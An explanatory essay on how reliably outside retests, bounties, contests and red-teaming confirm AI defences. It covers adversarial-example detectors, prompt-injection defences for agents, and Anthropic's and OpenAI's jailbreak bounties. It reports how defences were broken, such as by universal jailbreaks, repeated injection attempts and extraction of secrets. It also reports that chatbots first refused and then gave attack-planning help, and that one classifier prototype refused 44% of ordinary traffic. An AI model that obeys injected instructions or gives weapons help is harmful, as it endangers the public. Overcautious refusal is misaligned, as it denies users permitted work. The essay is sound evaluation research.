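Few AI defences come with a proof that covers the attacks people worry about, so the evidence for them is mainly from tests, and the developer usually runs the first one. Since 2017 outside researchers have repeated many of these tests, mostly on defences of image classifiers. The attacks use adversarial examples, the slightly altered images that certified robustness is meant to guard against. A mislabelled photograph seldom matters much, but these retests are the best record we have of how often outside testing confirms a developer's good results.

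### The retests of 2017, 2018 and 2020

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten detectors of adversarial examples, taken from the first seven papers on the subject. Such a detector is meant to spot and reject these inputs, much as a guardrail is meant to spot harmful requests. An attacker who knew how each detector worked could evade all ten. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little and two helped only with simple images. One detector caught 98.5% of adversarial examples when the attacker did not know it was there. When the attacker did know, every attempt succeeded, and the images needed only about 10% more change than without a detector.

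*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference whose developers claimed, without proof, that they resisted a fully informed attacker. Seven failed, six of them completely. A classifier using one of these seven was reported to label 80% of images correctly under attack. In the retest it labelled only 30% correctly, which is worse than an older method included in the defence achieves by itself.

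By 2020 developers were running adaptive tests on nearly all their defences, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and his colleagues retested 13 recent defences, which they chose from three top conferences to represent different ideas, and reported every result. All 13 did substantially worse than their developers had claimed, and most gave no real protection. Carlini (2020) writes in the blog post *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that only three of the 13 papers lacked an adaptive test. The developers of the other ten had deliberately attacked their own defences and missed weaknesses that four outsiders found within two months.

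Together, the three retests found failures in 30 of 32 defences, or 94%. All 32 had already done well in their developers' tests, so this figure estimates the chance that a break exists after a good result from the developer, without any need to guess the detection power of the developers' tests. Starting from that estimate, a clean retest by outsiders with a detection power of 0.9 would still leave a 60% chance of a break.

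The 94% failure rate is a reasonable starting point for judging a new defence if the only evidence for it is its developer's own paper. It does not apply directly to a company's guardrail, because the 32 defences were research prototypes, often built by a few people, and the retesters could inspect them completely, whereas a member of the public can only send messages to a guardrail. A defence also counted as a failure if it did much worse than claimed, even if it was still of some use.

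### How the developers' tests went wrong

The crudest error was to test a defence on a fixed set of adversarial examples made for an undefended classifier. This measures resistance only to an attacker who does not know that the defence exists. Carlini and Wagner used such an attacker as a bare minimum test in 2017, and six of the ten detectors they examined did much worse than expected even against it. According to the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, the two later regretted not making it clearer that this test was only a minimum, and they asked others to stop citing their paper to justify such weak tests.

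A less obvious error was to search badly. To find an adversarial example, a tester's program usually computes the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The program changes the image slightly in the direction that most increases the error, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Some defences make the gradient useless, often by accident. The search then gets stuck, and the developer wrongly concludes that there are no adversarial examples. Like the crews who listened for Flight 447's silent beacons, the developer has searched diligently with almost no chance of success. Seven of the nine defences from 2018 had this problem, which Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients.

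One of those teams dismissed a more thorough search as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such a search, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. By 2020 the problem was well known, and developers argued at length that it did not explain their own good results, but Carlini says it did in every case.

Many developers in the 2020 group had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues succeeded with well-known tools and simpler attacks than the developers had tried, so the developers' mistake was mostly in their method of testing.

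Persistence also matters, even for experts. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked one of the ten detectors with full knowledge of it, the detector caught 60% of their images. After they found and fixed the problem with their search, they succeeded 98% of the time. A developer testing the detector would have had little reason to continue after the first result.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combining weak defences did not make them significantly stronger against an attacker who knew about them. This is a reason to test a guardrail's classifiers together instead of adding up the protection each seems to give.

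Carlini blames the continuing failures partly on incentives. Someone who spends six months building a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish. Each of the main machine-learning conferences was receiving between 50 and 100 papers on such defences, and too few reviewers knew how to check them. Four years later, in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) reported breaking more than 30 published defences and complained that a top security conference had accepted papers with impossible claims two years in a row.

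One of those papers claimed over 60% accuracy at recognising handwritten digits when an attacker could change every pixel by half the range from black to white. Such an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey square, so no classifier can get more than about 10% right. The paper also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%). Carlini broke the defence by changing one line of the developers' test code. The developers repaired it twice, and each time changing one more line broke it again.

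### Checklists and planted weaknesses

Some errors in a test show up in its results even if nobody finds a better attack. According to the checklist in the 2019 guide, a search of many steps should do better than a single step, and attacks should succeed more often as the permitted change grows. With unlimited changes, an attack should always succeed. A tester who can see inside the classifier should do at least as well as one who cannot. If any of these checks fails, the fault is probably in the test, and the defence's good score is weak evidence that it resists attack.

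The guide also asks developers to publish their code and trained models. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them in their 2018 retest. But Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, because a useless defence can satisfy every item and some of the strongest known defences do not satisfy them all.

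Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, check a test more directly by planting a weakness and seeing whether the test finds it. They keep most of the defended classifier but retrain its last layer for each test image, so that it gives one label to copies of the image with small changes and another to copies with the largest changes the threat model allows. This guarantees that an adversarial example exists. They then run the developer's original attack on the altered classifier. If the attack finds nothing, its failure against the real defence is not good evidence that the defence is robust.

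The developers' attacks failed this check for 11 of 13 published defences. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. For detectors, they add a second check in which the attacker must find an image that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector can pass the first check but will fail the second.

Planting weaknesses comes close to measuring testers' detection power, but probably overestimates it, because natural weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones. A company could do something similar with a guardrail by secretly disabling its protection for one narrow kind of request and seeing whether the testers notice. If they miss the gap, their failure to find others is only weak evidence that none exist.

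### Language models and defences outside the model

Language models are harder to test well. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers have moved on to less clearly defined problems without having solved the problem of small changes to images. The results so far look similar to those of earlier retests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

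According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agent security still use a fixed attack and do not report false alarms. The survey notes that a defence that stops 95% of attacks is impractical if it also blocks 40% of legitimate actions.

Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke try to recognise malicious text or train the model to ignore it. Systems such as CaMeL and FIDES instead restrict what an agent may do by enforcing rules outside the model. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn that developers had tested these systems mainly on fixed sets of attacks, the same practice that had made the earlier defences look strong. They propose a standard adaptive test in which the attacker knows the rules and refines the attack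 against the actual monitor. Testers would report how often attacks succeed, how much useful work the agent still does, how often it asks the user for approval and how much the monitor slows it down.

They first applied the test to Progent, which checks each of an agent's tool calls against a list of permissions. The agent used a small open model, and they ran the whole study three times. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded.

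| Simulated tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly helped against the standard attack. The adaptive result is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, which is a sign of a poor attack according to the 2019 checklist. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their changes made the agent less likely to obey the injected instructions. In the office tasks, the attack failed even without a defence, so that part of the test could not have revealed a weakness in Progent. The researchers also used a single handwritten attack, although they propose an automated search.

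Narisetty and colleagues admit most of this and describe the result as preliminary. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on this kind of defence, so they had an interest in a good result. The protection also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack from 45% to 27%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Rules outside the model are plausibly harder to defeat than a classifier, because the attacker has to do harm through permitted actions or get the rules changed. Nobody has yet tested this with a strong attack on a capable agent.

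Later work in 2026 has begun to fill the gap, but without a common standard. *RATION* (2026), which presents an access-control system for agents, gives an informed attacker feedback from up to 200 runs per task and analyses the attacks that succeeded. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) compares several kinds of defence for agents that browse the web, but gives the attacker at most ten rounds. A defence that survives ten rounds might not survive 200, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

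### A margin of one bit

These failures matter more because the standard for machine-learning defences is often low to begin with. In the talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini uses a comparison by the computer scientist David Evans. A cipher is expected to limit an attack's probability of success to about 2^−128, and cryptographers consider it broken at 2^−127. For the security of ordinary computer systems, the corresponding figures are 2^−32 and 2^−20. A machine-learning defence is often expected to limit the probability only to 2^−1, or one half, and is considered broken at 2^0, when the attack always works.

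Losing a factor of two, or one bit, leaves the cipher with 127 bits and the machine-learning defence with none. A break in a cipher can therefore serve as an early warning. The 2011 attack on AES, for example, removed about two bits, and nobody had to stop using it. When a defence starts with one bit, the first serious flaw removes the whole margin, so it comes too late to serve as a warning.

A small margin also offers little protection when an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a one-half chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 99.9%. The chance of breaking a cipher on any one attempt is so small that even a trillion attempts make no practical difference.

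Repeating an attack helps a great deal, even though real attempts are not independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, in coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred, so some cases must have been much harder than others. In Evans's terms, the model had 4.4 bits of protection against one attempt and 0.7 bits against a hundred. An operator who limits attempts, for example by closing suspicious accounts, may gain more than one who slightly improves the classifier.

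For image classifiers, an attack's success rate is usually the share of test images on which it works, and the bits of security are the negative base-2 logarithm of that rate. An attacker who can choose the image can pick one on which the attack works. The best defence in the 2018 retest classified 47% of a standard set of small photographs correctly under attack, which gives it 0.9 bits. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten public models that score between 43% and 71% on the same set, with nearly the same limit on how much the attacker can change each image. The best of them has 1.8 bits, so years of further work have added about one bit.

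The comparison is slightly unfair, since cryptographers calculate a cipher's 2^−128 from the key length and the best known attack rather than measuring it by trying attacks. Testing alone could never support such a number. If a million independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about three in a million, or 2^−18, and only for attempts of the same kind. Showing that a guardrail has a margin like a cipher's would take a theory of why attacks fail as well as a longer test. Carlini makes a similar point by comparing the field to cryptography before Shannon.

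### What has lasted, and automated retests

Tramèr and colleagues do not dismiss the ideas behind the 13 defences. Some versions may help, but their developers would have to show it with a strong adaptive test. A failed defence can also teach researchers something. The 2017 retest showed that several supposed signs of an adversarial example were only signs of particular attacks. But Carlini found no deep new lesson in the failures of 2020, because developers were repeating mistakes that others had already explained.

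A few approaches have withstood retests. The two defences that survived the 2018 retest both used adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on correctly labelled adversarial examples. In 2022 Zimmermann and colleagues wrote that, among defences without a proof of robustness, only adversarial training and its variants had still not been circumvented. Certified methods, which do have such a proof, have also resisted attack within their narrow guarantees.

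The two defences that survived the 2018 retest had been published with modest claims. The claim for one was only 16% accuracy under attack, and the retest found 15%. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training also works poorly for large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and does not protect against kinds of change left out of the training.

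Independent retests would be more common if they took less work. For image classifiers, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack, a set of attacks that needs no manual tuning, as the standard tool behind a public leaderboard. AutoAttack makes results comparable and exposes many careless claims. But a fixed set of attacks is not an adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive tests cannot be automated because each defence needs its own attack.

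AI agents that can read a defence's code and write an attack for it may disprove the defence's claimed robustness. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 51 implementations of real defences and 24 simplified ones from a training course. An agent succeeded if it cut a classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level. In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent succeeded against 11 of the 51 real defences, and an attempt cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. In the final version, from July 2025, several agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025).

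If nearly all the real defences had a break, as the earlier retests suggest, the agents' detection power was around 0.37. If they found no break in a defence, the probability that it had one would fall only from 94% to 90%. But those agents are well over a year old, and AI has improved greatly since then, as the attack on HAWK showed. In 2026 an AI coding agent also designed attacks on language-model defences that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. An automated retest today would almost certainly have more detection power, but measuring it on the same 51 implementations would be more useful than guessing.

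Getting a defence to run may now be harder than attacking it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues found 211 suitable papers with public code, but got the defences from only 46 of them working after a few hours on each. No agent in the March study broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated software library. Companies rarely publish their guardrails, so outsiders can run cheap adaptive retests only if the companies provide a working copy. The developers already have one and could run such a test, at a few dollars per attempt, before publishing any claim.

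## Bounties and public challenges

A company can have outsiders test its guardrail without giving them a copy. It lets them attack the running system and offers a reward, or bounty, to whoever first shows a specified kind of break. The company learns about a real weakness if somebody claims the bounty, and can advertise the fact if nobody does, as sellers of encryption products did long before chatbots existed.

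### Cracking contests

Schneier (1998), in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, called cracking contests "a terrible way to demonstrate security". He thought most had unfair rules. A real codebreaker may know everything about a system except the key, and can take credit for showing that it is weaker than advertised, even if the attack is impractical. Contest organisers often hide the algorithm, hand out an encrypted file and accept only the decrypted text as a win. In the mid-1980s the designers of a cipher called FEAL offered a prize for decrypting one file. Nobody won, but cryptographers later broke FEAL in several ways, so the contest was evidently poor at detecting the cipher's serious flaws.

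Schneier also objected that nobody controls who enters or what they try. Ten people who each spend 100 hours may all try the same things, and they may not be competent. The prize is usually too small to attract the people who could win it. At $125 an hour, his conservative rate for a competent cryptanalyst, $10,000 pays for two weeks of work and $1 million for about four years. An expert with a one-in-ten chance of winning $100,000 should therefore put in about two weeks.

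The messaging service Telegram offered $300,000 to anyone who could decipher its users' secret chats, enough to pay for more than a year of an expert's time at Schneier's rate. The rules were more realistic than most because contestants could take the place of Telegram's server and tamper with the traffic. Telegram announced in *Crypto Contest Ends* that nobody had won. But a contestant who found a serious flaw but could not use it to read the messages would not have won. Telegram's permanent bounty programme is better in this respect because it pays for any report that leads to a change in the code or configuration.

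Schneier made an exception for a few contests, including one in which his own team offered $10,000 for the best criticism of its cipher Twofish by an outsider, whatever the criticism showed. The cipher was completely public, and the organisers did not define a successful attack in advance. They would learn how far the best attacker got, which is much more useful than learning that nobody reached a fixed target.

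### The SIKE prize

In June 2021 Microsoft offered prizes for breaking two small versions of SIKE, a key-agreement scheme that was broken in 2022. The prize was $5,000 for the smaller version and $50,000 for the larger, and winners had to explain their method and the computing power they used. The algorithm was public, and anyone could check a solution. Costello (2021) wrote in *The Case for SIKE* that both versions had significantly less than 64 bits of security by the SIKE team's analysis, and urged the designers of other schemes to set similar challenges.

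A miniature version of a scheme lets people check the designers' estimates for the full one, as a cipher with fewer rounds does. According to Microsoft's *SIKE Cryptographic Challenge* (2021), Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto claimed the smaller prize after 80 days. The larger one was still unclaimed 13 months after the launch. Observers had good reason to be encouraged at that point, since the rules were fair and somebody capable had clearly been trying.

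Castryck and Decru claimed the larger prize on 22 July 2022. Their program solved that challenge in under five minutes on one processor core (Sutherland 2022, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*), and it also broke the full-size versions. The contest had been a reasonable test of how far known methods could get, but it was much less likely to reveal an attack that depended on unfamiliar geometry. $50,000 would pay an expert for only ten weeks of looking for such an attack.

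An unclaimed prize is weak evidence unless the attackers had a full description of the system, enough time and a reward that justified the work. The organisers must also count any attack that would matter in real use as a win. SIKE's prize met these conditions better than most, but the scheme was still broken.

### Anthropic's prototype

The best-documented bounties for an AI guardrail are Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers write a constitution, a list of rules for what the model may and may not discuss. A language model generates examples of permitted and prohibited content, and the developers train the classifiers on them.

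Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a two-month test of a prototype in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They chose 405 people from 800 applicants through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, and 183 took an active part. Participants received a description of the system and ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get all ten answered. An automatic grader with a checklist for each question counted an answer if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as answers from a model without safeguards.

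No participant succeeded, though nine of the 113 reports they submitted got substantial answers to more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report got more than five answers, and no participant got more than six even by combining reports.

Anthropic usually describes this as more than 3,000 hours of testing. Sharma and colleagues' best estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They based this on usage logs and participants' own reports of their hours, which may be too high. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 an hour, mostly for partial successes. Even before adjusting for inflation, that is far below Schneier's $125. Many participants had jailbreaking experience, but people with better-paid work had little financial reason to stay for long.

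The result depended heavily on how a break was defined. One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but an error in the surrounding software had let the model send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a break because the classifier had worked. That is fair in a study of classifiers, but an attacker would still have received the answers. Their result therefore supports a claim about the classifiers, not about the whole system that participants attacked.

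The grader also scored some attacks too highly. The highest-scoring reports mostly contained long answers to innocent-sounding versions of the questions. These answers matched many items on the checklist, but Sharma and colleagues read them and found that they were often of little practical use. A bounty tests the organisers' definition of success as well as their guardrail, and participants will attack whichever is weaker.

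Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because they think a beginner would need detailed and reliable help with nearly every step of a complicated project. Their simple model of this is based on their best participant, who got detailed answers to six questions out of ten. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting detailed help with each step of a ten-step project, the chance of getting it for all ten is 0.6%. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. But in the test, only four reports got past the guardrail on the hardest question and more than 30 did on the easiest, so an attacker's chance of success depends heavily on which steps they need help with.

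The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site. No company could sell such a product, so Anthropic had to show that a more permissive version would also resist attack.

### The public demo of February 2025

Anthropic revised the system by describing harmless topics more fully, resetting the thresholds and using smaller classifiers. The revised classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. In an automated test with 10,000 generated attacks, they cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then let the public attack a revised version for a week. The table compares the two human tests.

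| | Prototype | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183, by invitation | 339, open to the public |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, on all four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One resubmission per report | Automatic grading during the attack |
| Largest single prize offered | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day |
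| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline case |

Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants (one of them a pair) did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) classifies one of their methods as a universal jailbreak and another as borderline, because the participant who found it had to adapt it to some questions and supply parts of one answer. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the other two used several separate jailbreaks. Somebody who wanted only those eight answers could have used any of the four participants' methods. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 altogether, more than it had promised.

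The demo provides a rough way to estimate the detection power of the earlier test. Participants found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If people come across such jailbreaks at random and at that average rate, the chance of finding at least one in 4,720 hours is

1 − e^(−4,720/3,700) = 0.72

Suppose a test has probability d = 0.72 of finding a break if one exists. If the chance of a break was 50% before the test, finding none lowers it to 22%. If it was 90%, which is closer to the record of untried machine-learning defences, the same result lowers it only to 72%.

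A single discovery is a poor basis for estimating a rate. The standard 95% confidence interval for d runs from 3% to more than 99%. The figure of 0.72 may also be too high, because the prototype was much stricter, so any universal jailbreak against it was probably harder to find, and its testers got feedback more slowly. On the other hand, Anthropic had selected those testers for their experience and given them two months. The estimate mainly shows that testers can spend several thousand hours without finding a break that somebody could find in the next few thousand.

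If participants spread their hours evenly over the week, they had spent about 2,600 hours by the end of the fifth day. If Anthropic had planned a five-day demo, it could have truthfully reported that a second test had found no universal jailbreak, even though the system was vulnerable to one. Nobody can tell whether the extra time or the prize money led participants to find it, because Anthropic announced the money only on the third day.

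Anthropic points out that the demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. The grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by trying the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal operation it could investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger them and fix weaknesses as they appear. Both points are reasonable, but a bounty leaves out some capable attackers, including anyone who would rather use a jailbreak than report it.

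### The next generation

Anthropic continued with private bounties, offering up to $25,000 in May 2025 for universal jailbreaks against unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and then moved the participants to Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on public forums, which may reveal some that their inventors would never submit.

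*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounty results for four designs. The oldest has separate classifiers for requests and answers. The "exchange" design has one classifier that judges each answer together with the request. In the two-stage design, a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. The production design also has two stages, but its first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal computations. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers on more than five of eight questions.

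| Design | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty | Computing cost relative to oldest design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% |
| Exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% |

The savings in compute are impressive. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the production design adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, and that it flagged only 0.05% of requests in a month of real traffic. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues call the production design the most robust of the four because participants found only 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, against 0.019 for the oldest design. But that rate is based on one discovery in 198,000 queries. There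 would be a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in that many queries if the production design were exactly as vulnerable as the two-stage design, and a 12% chance if it were as vulnerable as the oldest.

The tests changed along with the designs. For the last two, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants practice questions with their checklists. It also reduced the rewards for less universal attacks, which may have led people to report fewer of them. These changes probably made the search for universal jailbreaks more effective, but they make the rates harder to compare.

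Participants in the two-stage bounty found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, but according to a footnote, experts working outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A large bounty can therefore miss universal jailbreaks. The production design's bounty had only about a third as many queries, so its unclaimed top prize is, on its own, weak evidence that the design resists attack.

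The formula gives a similar answer. At the rate participants found universal jailbreaks in the oldest design, 198,000 queries would have had a 68% chance of turning up at least one. If a universal jailbreak in the production design were equally easy to find, the clean test would lower a 50% probability that one exists to 24%. If finding one takes the kind of effort that the outside experts put in, d is much smaller and Anthropic learns little from the clean test.

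Effort in these challenges should be measured in hours as well as queries. The finders of the four universal jailbreaks against the oldest design reported spending an average of 27 hours on each, and the one against the exchange design took 100. At Schneier's rate, the top reward of $25,000 for those two designs covers 200 hours, so the work was a good bargain for the people who succeeded. But participants spent a total of about 1,736 hours on the production design, which is less than a year's work for one person.

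Outsiders can do these calculations only because Anthropic published the number of queries, the number of breaks and the definition of a break. Cryptographers have asked AI companies to report nearly the same facts about their failed attacks on ciphers.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has offered bounties for universal jailbreaks since July 2025, on more confidential terms. The table shows how the offer has changed.

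| Announced | Model | Questions | Reward for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, only in the Codex desktop app | Five, on biology | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | Number not announced | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set the pattern for later bounties. OpenAI invited biology red-teamers it already trusted, and it vetted other applicants based on their track record and a short plan. Every participant signed a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications. The full reward would go to the first participant to find a single prompt that got all ten questions answered from a fresh chat. The first team to get all ten answered using several prompts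 would receive $10,000.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept these terms but required the winning prompt not to trigger moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) halved the number of questions and dropped the $10,000 prize, though OpenAI could still make smaller awards for partial successes. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the main reward.

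Fewer questions make a bounty easier to win. A prompt with an independent 80% chance of success on each question would succeed on all of them 11% of the time if there were ten questions and 33% if there were five. The rule that one prompt must work on every question makes winning harder, but a real attacker can use a different prompt for each. A permanent programme is a clear improvement because testers can continue beyond a few weeks and start on each new model when it arrives.

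The higher reward is difficult to interpret. OpenAI may have raised it because nobody had won, because too few skilled people had applied, or because somebody had won and the company wanted more such reports. Confidentiality may also have raised the reward. Schneier observed that good cryptanalysts prefer work they can publish, and testers who sign OpenAI's agreement give up the chance to publish.

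OpenAI does not say in any of the four announcements how many people took part, how long they worked or whether anyone won. Outsiders can learn from the announcements that OpenAI takes the risk seriously enough to pay for attacks, and what it would count as a break. But the announcements give them no reason to change their estimate of how likely GPT-5.6 is to have a universal jailbreak. OpenAI has not promised to announce a winner, so its silence does not show that nobody won.

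OpenAI has a good reason to keep working jailbreaks secret when they could help someone make a biological weapon. That reason hardly applies to the number of participants, the hours they spent and the number of successful reports. Anthropic published these figures for its prototype without giving attackers much help.

Bounties are also only a small part of OpenAI's testing. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks automatically. Even at a dollar an hour, that would cost 14 times the new reward. A bounty is worth adding to such a search mainly if it attracts people who think of attacks the search would miss.

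### Contests in which teams attack each other

The people who attacked the AES candidates included the designers of rival ciphers, who had the skill and a motive. The nearest AI counterpart is a contest held at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest. Defending teams had to stop a chatbot from revealing a six-character secret in its instructions. They could add instructions and filter the chatbot's answers. Other teams then tried to extract the secret, and a team could play both roles.

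The organisers first checked that each chatbot was still useful for ordinary requests, since one that refused everything would be impossible to break. They accepted 44 of 72 defences. Attackers could practise freely on copies with random secrets before trying to extract the real one. A team that broke a defence in a single chat earned 1,000 points, less 50 for each further chat it needed. Early successes earned a bonus. Each time another team broke the same defence, the points for breaking it fell by 15% for every team that had done so, which gave teams a reason to work on defences that others could not break.

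Attackers broke all 44 defences at least once. They succeeded in only 4% of the 137,063 chats, so a defender who counted chats could have reported blocking 96% of them. But when results are counted by team, attackers broke the defence in 610 of the 1,186 cases (51%) in which a team attacked one. The 51% figure is much more useful to a defender, because an attacker can keep trying.

Two teams, Hestia and WreckTheLine, finished in the top three both as defenders and as attackers. Participants often assumed, usually correctly, that their rivals had built defences like their own. Having designers attack each other's work is useful because they know which shortcuts are tempting and are not attached to a rival's design.

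Unlike in the AES competition, attackers in this contest could not read the defences, although the best teams inferred the workings of many of them. Attackers broke every defence, so the winner was the one that the fewest teams broke. The models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, were much weaker than today's, and protecting a short string is a narrow task. Debenedetti and colleagues reasonably see the narrowness as a warning, because the defenders failed even though they knew exactly which characters to block, whereas a company's guardrail has to recognise harmful ideas in any wording. The organisers published all the accepted defences and chats, so anyone can check their conclusions or test a new method on the same material.

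Amazon has since organised a similar contest for AI coding assistants. According to *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025), the company funded ten university teams, five to build safe assistants and five to build automated attackers, and set them against each other in a series of tournaments. Code-analysis software and human experts identified malicious answers, according to an Amazon explanation quoted on a University of California, Santa Barbara page, and the scores also reflected how varied the attacks were and whether the assistants still wrote working code. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge highlights secure AI development under real attack scenarios* (2025) names the winners as a defending team from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and an attacking team from Purdue University.

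The 2026 edition concerned software agents. Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* describes six tournament rounds from March to August and a final in September, after which every team would publish a paper on its methods. ACL's *Call for Proposals* (2025) said the winners would be announced in October 2026. Repeated rounds improve on a one-week demo because defenders can repair what attackers find and attackers can then study the repair. In Amazon's first contest, however, the attackers and defenders were separate teams, so it lost some of the benefit of having designers attack each other's work.

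## Commissioned red-teaming and the measured cost of an attack

In commissioned red-teaming, a developer or a government chooses the attackers, gives them a fixed budget and pays them whether or not they find anything. The attackers often get more access than the public, such as a description of the guardrail or a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, and they write a report on their work. Their effort is easier to measure than that of bounty participants, who decide for themselves what to try and when to give up. A red team's failure to find a break can therefore be good evidence if the report records what the team did.

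Developers commission red-teaming before a launch, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5, and governments also do their own. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes how a team at the UK AI Security Institute attacks the guardrails of most leading developers, reports the flaws it finds and helps fix them. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities in its work with OpenAI and Anthropic.

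The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, used a simpler method, posing as ordinary users. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the GAO's four covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in two scenarios. All four chatbots refused at first but later gave information that the GAO judged viable for planning attacks. Four tests are far too few to measure how often attackers would succeed, though they are enough to prove that a weakness exists.

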